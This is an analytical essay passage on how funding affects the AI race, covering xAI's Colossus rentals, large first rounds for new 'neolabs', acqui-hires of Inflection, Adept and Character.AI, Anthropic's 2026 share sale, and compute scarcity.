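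SpaceX now rents computers to Musk's competitors. It had 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment by June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. Heffernan reports that Anthropic rents all of the original Colossus for $1.25 billion a month, and that Google and the start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $920 million and $150 million a month for other capacity. The three deals total about $7 billion a quarter, nearly as much as SpaceX's AI business spent on equipment in early 2026. By December the second cluster, Colossus 2, was connected to the power grid. Musk said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt more, but Skidmore notes that the grid operator did not confirm the figure.

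xAI's effect on the race is therefore larger than Grok's place in it would suggest. Most of Nvidia's chips would have found other buyers if Musk had stayed out, but the power plants and the fast construction in Memphis were at least partly additional, and Anthropic now has the use of them. A new lab that falls behind can still speed up the leaders by renting them its computers.

### Founders who needed no investor, but did need a reason

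DeepSeek and xAI also strengthen the replacement argument for people who fund other labs. If rich founders will keep starting labs with their own money, a funder who declines to back a new lab makes the field only slightly smaller. Under the waiting-time formula, each additional lab shortens the wait by less than the one before.

Few founders could pay to start a lab themselves, and earlier labs influenced both of these two. DeepSeek set out in 2023 to replicate ChatGPT as well as to study AGI, according to Yu, although Liang had been buying chips since before ChatGPT existed. The influence is clearer in Musk's case. *Tycoons in a knife fight* describes xAI as a company "fuelled by grievance" against OpenAI, which he had helped to found and then lost. Without OpenAI, he would have had the same fortune but much less reason to spend it on a rival lab. Part of xAI's effect, including any effect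 Colossus had on Meta's building plans, may therefore be a consequence of the money that started OpenAI.

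## The funding market of 2024 to 2026

Researchers no longer need a fortune like Liang's or Musk's to start a lab. Since 2024, several teams have raised a billion dollars or more before they had anything to sell. Because so many investors want to fund new labs, a lab's first investor may be about as easy to replace as an investor who buys a few more shares in OpenAI. If so, the distinction between existence funding and scale funding matters less.

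### A billion dollars to start with

In the autumn of 2025 Ben Spector, a PhD student at Stanford University, asked investors to back a research lab called Flapping Airplanes. He had a new idea for training models, but no product in mind and no ordinary pitch deck. Venture firms "jumped at the chance", according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. The lab raised $180 million in January 2026. It is one of several dozen "neolabs", start-ups that put long-term research ahead of early profits.

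The founders who raise the most are usually much better known than Spector. The table lists some of the largest first rounds and two smaller ones that soon led to much larger rounds.

| Lab | First round | Amount | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | September 2024 | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global |
| Reflection AI | March 2025 | $130 million, in two rounds announced together | Sequoia, Lightspeed, CRV |
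| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, AMD |
| Project Prometheus | November 2025 | $6.2 billion | Jeff Bezos, who also helps run it |
| Humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | SV Angel, Nvidia, Bezos |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1 billion | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Bezos, Nvidia |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google |
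| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Alphabet |

AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, set a European record for a first funding round in March 2026, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). It had 12 employees at the time (DT Next, *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*). The record lasted seven weeks, until David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence (announced by the company's law firm, Cooley, in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). Reflection AI, which already had funding, raised another $2 billion in October 2025. Mirendil raised $1 billion in November 2026, five months after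 its launch (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026).

For founders like these, the replacement probability of any single investor must be very high. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research when ChatGPT came out, started Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), which announced the money, reports that investors offered more than the company took and that over 200 individuals joined the round. Discovery Loop would still exist if one of them had declined.

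Even companies that might have to compete with the new labs are helping to fund them. Google was an unlikely backer for OpenAI in 2019, but by the end of 2026 Google or Alphabet had invested in Ineffable, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, all led by former Google employees. The British government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested in Ineffable (Quartz, 2026). Nvidia has backed most of the labs in the table and sells chips to this kind of company (CNA, *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation*). If a worried investor declines now, chip makers, governments and rival labs all have their own reasons to invest instead.

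This evidence is incomplete because nobody publishes a list of labs that failed to raise money. Flapping Airplanes suggests that a founder doesn't have to be famous to raise money, but Spector did come from a leading university and had a background investors prized.

### What a first round buys

No lab in the table is publicly known to have trained a frontier model, but five of the nine raised their first money in 2026, so it is too early to judge them on this. Of the older labs, Reflection AI raised its $2 billion to build an open model, according to Mint. By contrast, Sutskever, who co-founded SSI after leaving OpenAI and has raised $3 billion in all, told an interviewer that he had some promising ideas to investigate, but did not commit to a product. Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt open models that other companies trained.

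Several founders think ordinary language models are a dead end. LeCun wants to build systems that predict the consequences of actions, and Silver wants one that learns from its own experience instead of human writing. A single lab could shift the arrival of advanced AI by years if one of them is right. If they are wrong, their labs may never reach the frontier and will have given OpenAI and Google little reason to hurry.

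A new lab that wants to match the largest models by ordinary methods can't do it with its first round of funding. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic has committed to spending more than $70 billion on computing over 12 months. At that rate, Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would last about six days. Much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, the round that determines whether such a lab joins the frontier may be its third or fourth, for tens of billions of dollars, and far fewer investors can replace each other at that size.

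The 120-day speed-up in the earlier invented example assumed that the new lab becomes a serious competitor. If only one new lab in 20 does (another invented number), the average speed-up falls to 6 days, barely more than the growth cheque's 5. With a replacement probability of 99%, the founding cheque's expected effect is about an hour and a half. In a boom, there can be almost no difference between the two kinds of funding for an investor who has no idea which lab will succeed.

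### Start-ups that large companies absorbed

An estimate of one new lab in 20 may be too pessimistic, but the previous wave of start-ups doesn't suggest a high rate either. In 2024, three of the best-funded start-ups in that wave lost their leaders to large companies within six months.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Inflection raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024 it claimed that its newest model was close to GPT-4, and less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models.

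Adept, which was building software that could operate other software, raised $65 million in April 2022 and another $350 million a year later. Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and part of his team in June 2024. That August, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had left to found Character.AI. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence from Character.AI, which had raised less than $200 million.

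Although these labs no longer counted as rivals, the money spent on them contributed to the large companies' later effect on the race. Microsoft got a team that could build large models without OpenAI, so Inflection's investors may have helped create a competitor inside Microsoft. Shazeer went on to help lead Gemini at Google, though he might never have left if Google had released his chatbot in 2021.

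These deals also make founding money easier to replace. Investors in Inflection and Character.AI reportedly got at least their money back, although neither company became what they had hoped. An investor who expects Google or Microsoft to buy out a struggling team can be less careful about backing the next team.

A large round doesn't guarantee that a lab's founders will stay. Daniel Gross, who founded SSI with Sutskever and Daniel Levy, left for Meta in 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of Thinking Machines' founders, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

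This is how new industries usually develop. Janeway and colleagues describe research on 46 products, including cars, television and penicillin, which found that many firms rushed into each market and many later dropped out. The usual explanation is that firms try many versions of a product while nobody knows what customers want, and those with the wrong version drop out once one design has won.

### One investor's place in Anthropic's share sale

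Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 shows what happens to a marginal dollar. The company first offered 801.4 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and its founders offered another 23.6 million of their own. By 12 November, orders had reached about six times the shares available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). A few days later they had reached nearly seven times, and Anthropic then increased both the number of shares and the price.

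| | First offered | Finally sold |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70–78 | $83 |
| Shares sold by Anthropic | 801.4 million | 956.4 million |
| Shares sold by its founders | 23.6 million | 23.6 million |
| Extra shares that the banks could buy | Not yet bought | 147 million |
| Private sale to business partners | $26 billion | $26 billion |

The final numbers come from Anthropic (2026) and from its later statement that the banks had bought all the extra shares (Anthropic). The public sale raised $93.5 billion, about $2 billion of which went to the founders. Including the private sale, Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees.

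Orders amounted to roughly $500 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*, so each dollar of orders got about 19 cents' worth of shares on average. If the shares had been divided evenly, a fund that ordered $1 billion would have received $187 million of them. Had it cancelled, $499 billion of orders would have remained, every other buyer would have received about 0.2% more, and Anthropic would have raised the same amount. The bankers did not divide the shares evenly. They told investors that Anthropic would put existing backers first, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. But the article also reports that investors were passing on parts of their allocations to other buyers for a fee, so another buyer would soon have taken the fund's place.

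Investors often order more shares than they want because they expect to receive fewer than they order, so the $500 billion in orders exaggerates the demand. If only a third of that demand was real, it would still have exceeded the value of the shares by more than $70 billion. Anthropic also sold 19% more shares than it had first offered, not counting the banks' extra shares, at a price above its own price range, and this is better evidence of demand than the orders.

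If enough investors had withdrawn to lower the share price by a dollar, Anthropic would have received $1.1 billion less, or just under 1% of the total. It could still have raised the same money for computers by selling another 13.5 million shares, which would have left its existing shareholders with a slightly smaller part of the company.

It is not obvious that Anthropic urgently needed more money in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the company's statement to American regulators that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. At that date it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93% of the total raised and enough to cover the next year's computing commitments almost twice.

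Although any one buyer was replaceable, the sale as a whole may still have mattered a good deal. By the end of September Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and half of that falls due by 2030. Credit agencies rate its bonds one notch below investment grade, so a larger reserve could persuade suppliers to sign long contracts and lenders to charge less. A failed sale could also have hurt other labs. An investor at Peter Thiel's family office warned in an interview reported by Business Today that a weak debut would play a prominent part in a "massive correction" for AI companies.

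The replacement probability can differ even among leading labs in the same year. Fortune (2026) described "rabid" competition for second-hand Anthropic shares but reported less demand for OpenAI's.

### When computers are scarcer than money

Money speeds up research only if a lab can buy something useful with it. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that it competes for computing with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources", Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. Anthropic also pointed out that most of the world's capacity for making advanced chips is in Taiwan and that efforts to build enough elsewhere are at an early stage. The chips need a type of fast memory that only a few companies make, and a data centre full of them needs as much electricity as a city. An analyst explained in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that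 when supply runs short, Anthropic has to limit its customers' use, turn new customers away, or buy scarcer capacity that may cost more.

How much of an extra dollar turns into computing depends on how strongly suppliers respond to higher prices. Let e be the percentage by which the supply of computing grows when its price rises by 1%. If other buyers keep their budgets the same, then for a small increase in spending:

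**share of an extra dollar that adds computing = e / (1 + e)**

Suppose that all buyers together spend $100 billion a year and one lab spends another $1 billion. In the short run chip factories are full, so e might be 0.25. The price then rises by 0.8% and the amount of computing by 0.2%. The lab gets $992 million worth of computing at the old price, but all the existing budgets now buy $792 million less, and the industry gains only $200 million worth. Over several years, as manufacturers build factories and power plants, e might rise to 4. In that case $800 million of the $1 billion adds computing. (The values of e are invented, and nobody has a good estimate for AI chips.)

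Anthropic's rental of Colossus from Musk's companies fits the short-run case. An investor at Iconiq Capital told Semafor that early in 2026 his firm had wondered how Anthropic would find enough computing to keep up with demand. The rental, at $1.25 billion a month, supplied some of that computing. The deal includes more than 220,000 chips, according to PitchBook (2026). It runs until May 2029 unless one side gives 90 days' notice.

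That is at most about $7.80 an hour per chip, almost four times the $2 that DeepSeek assumed when it calculated the cost of V3. Scarcity may explain only part of the difference, because Colossus has some newer chips and the contract may include other services. The chips already existed, so if xAI would otherwise have trained Grok on them, Anthropic's money moved computing capacity from one lab to another without adding any, at least until Musk's companies spend the rent on new clusters.

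When chips are scarce, investors who make them may be harder to replace than other investors. The $26 billion private sale went to Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and the chip maker TSMC. They received non-voting shares, a class that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held mainly by business partners. An investment fund could easily have supplied Micron's cash, but not its memory. It is plausible that owning shares makes Micron more willing to reserve memory for Anthropic, but this is unproven, since Micron also sells memory to companies it has no stake in.

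Amazon's deals connect the money and the hardware more directly. Anthropic agreed to spend a $5 billion investment from Amazon on Amazon's own chips, according to *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon*. At the time, a surge of new subscribers had contributed to outages.

When chips are scarce, a new lab that rents them mostly displaces other labs' research, so it affects the race mainly through its rivals' response. Rivals can bring forward a release or cut a safety test without using extra chips. New labs also attract people who might not otherwise have worked on commercial AI. Mint reports that neolabs are drawing promising students away from universities, where they would have had much less computing power.

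### Did earlier labs create the boom?

All this makes the replacement argument look strong in 2026. But investors are looking for the next OpenAI, as Mint puts it, which they could not do before OpenAI existed. If earlier labs created the demand for shares in AI companies, their funders cannot cite that demand as proof that their own money was replaceable.

After Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, people who worry about AI argued about where the money would have gone otherwise. One participant thought it would have gone to a company with no interest in safety, and likened Anthropic to a tax on enthusiasm for AI, perhaps as high as 50%, with the proceeds spent on making AI safe. Another replied that without Anthropic no such company would have been remotely competitive with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had nothing to invest in. The first rival to Google's and OpenAI's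 models had come from people who built OpenAI's.

Others suggested that Amazon's money could have gone to xAI or Inflection. A critic of Anthropic answered that these two had arguably taken off only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had made the race so intense. The other side thought they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The critic then narrowed the claim, saying that without Anthropic they might not have attracted such huge sums so soon.

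The dates don't fit either story very well. Inflection raised its first $225 million months before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot have been the reason it started. Anthropic was already a year old by then, but Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and Hoffman had funded OpenAI since its early days, so neither needed Anthropic to give him the idea. Musk's quarrel was with OpenAI. The claim about speed is easier to defend. Inflection's $1.3 billion and xAI's billions came after ChatGPT, and if the rumour about Anthropic hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT, some of that money probably arrived a few months sooner.

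The dispute over Anthropic makes little difference to the case against early funders in general. If ChatGPT started the boom, responsibility shifts from Anthropic's early funders to the people who kept OpenAI alive until 2022, whose money was also existence funding. Clearing both groups would require showing that the boom would have come at about the same time without either lab.

The research that Janeway and colleagues review gives that idea some support. Firms rushed into cars and television before a venture capital industry existed, so a promising technology seems able to attract many firms without any particular investor. Google had a working chatbot by 2021, so sooner or later someone would have shown the public what such models could do. But firms rush into an industry after a product has appeared, and Google had decided not to release its own. Without OpenAI, the boom might easily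 have started a year or two later.

Earlier labs also trained many of the people who are raising money now. The founding team of Humans& came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Investors in 2026 can back a team that has already built a frontier model at another lab, but hardly any such teams existed in 2015.

Iconiq's reversal on Anthropic shows how quickly the market changed. The firm led a $13 billion round for Anthropic in 2025 after earlier passing on the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO*. Iconiq's founder now wishes it had invested even more. Iconiq would have replaced a missing investor in Anthropic in 2025, but not a few years earlier.

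Adept is the best evidence for Tallinn's belief that some venture money was available to former OpenAI leaders before the boom. Luan had been a vice president at OpenAI, and venture firms gave him $65 million seven months before ChatGPT came out. But that was about half of what Anthropic had raised a year earlier, and Adept had a more obvious product to sell.

An investor deciding today can use today's replacement probability, whatever made it so high. If Discovery Loop had 200 other backers, it doesn't matter to the 201st that OpenAI's donors helped bring them in. Someone who donated to OpenAI in 2016 cannot use the same figure, because the investors who would replace that donor today were not yet interested, and the donation may have helped change their minds.
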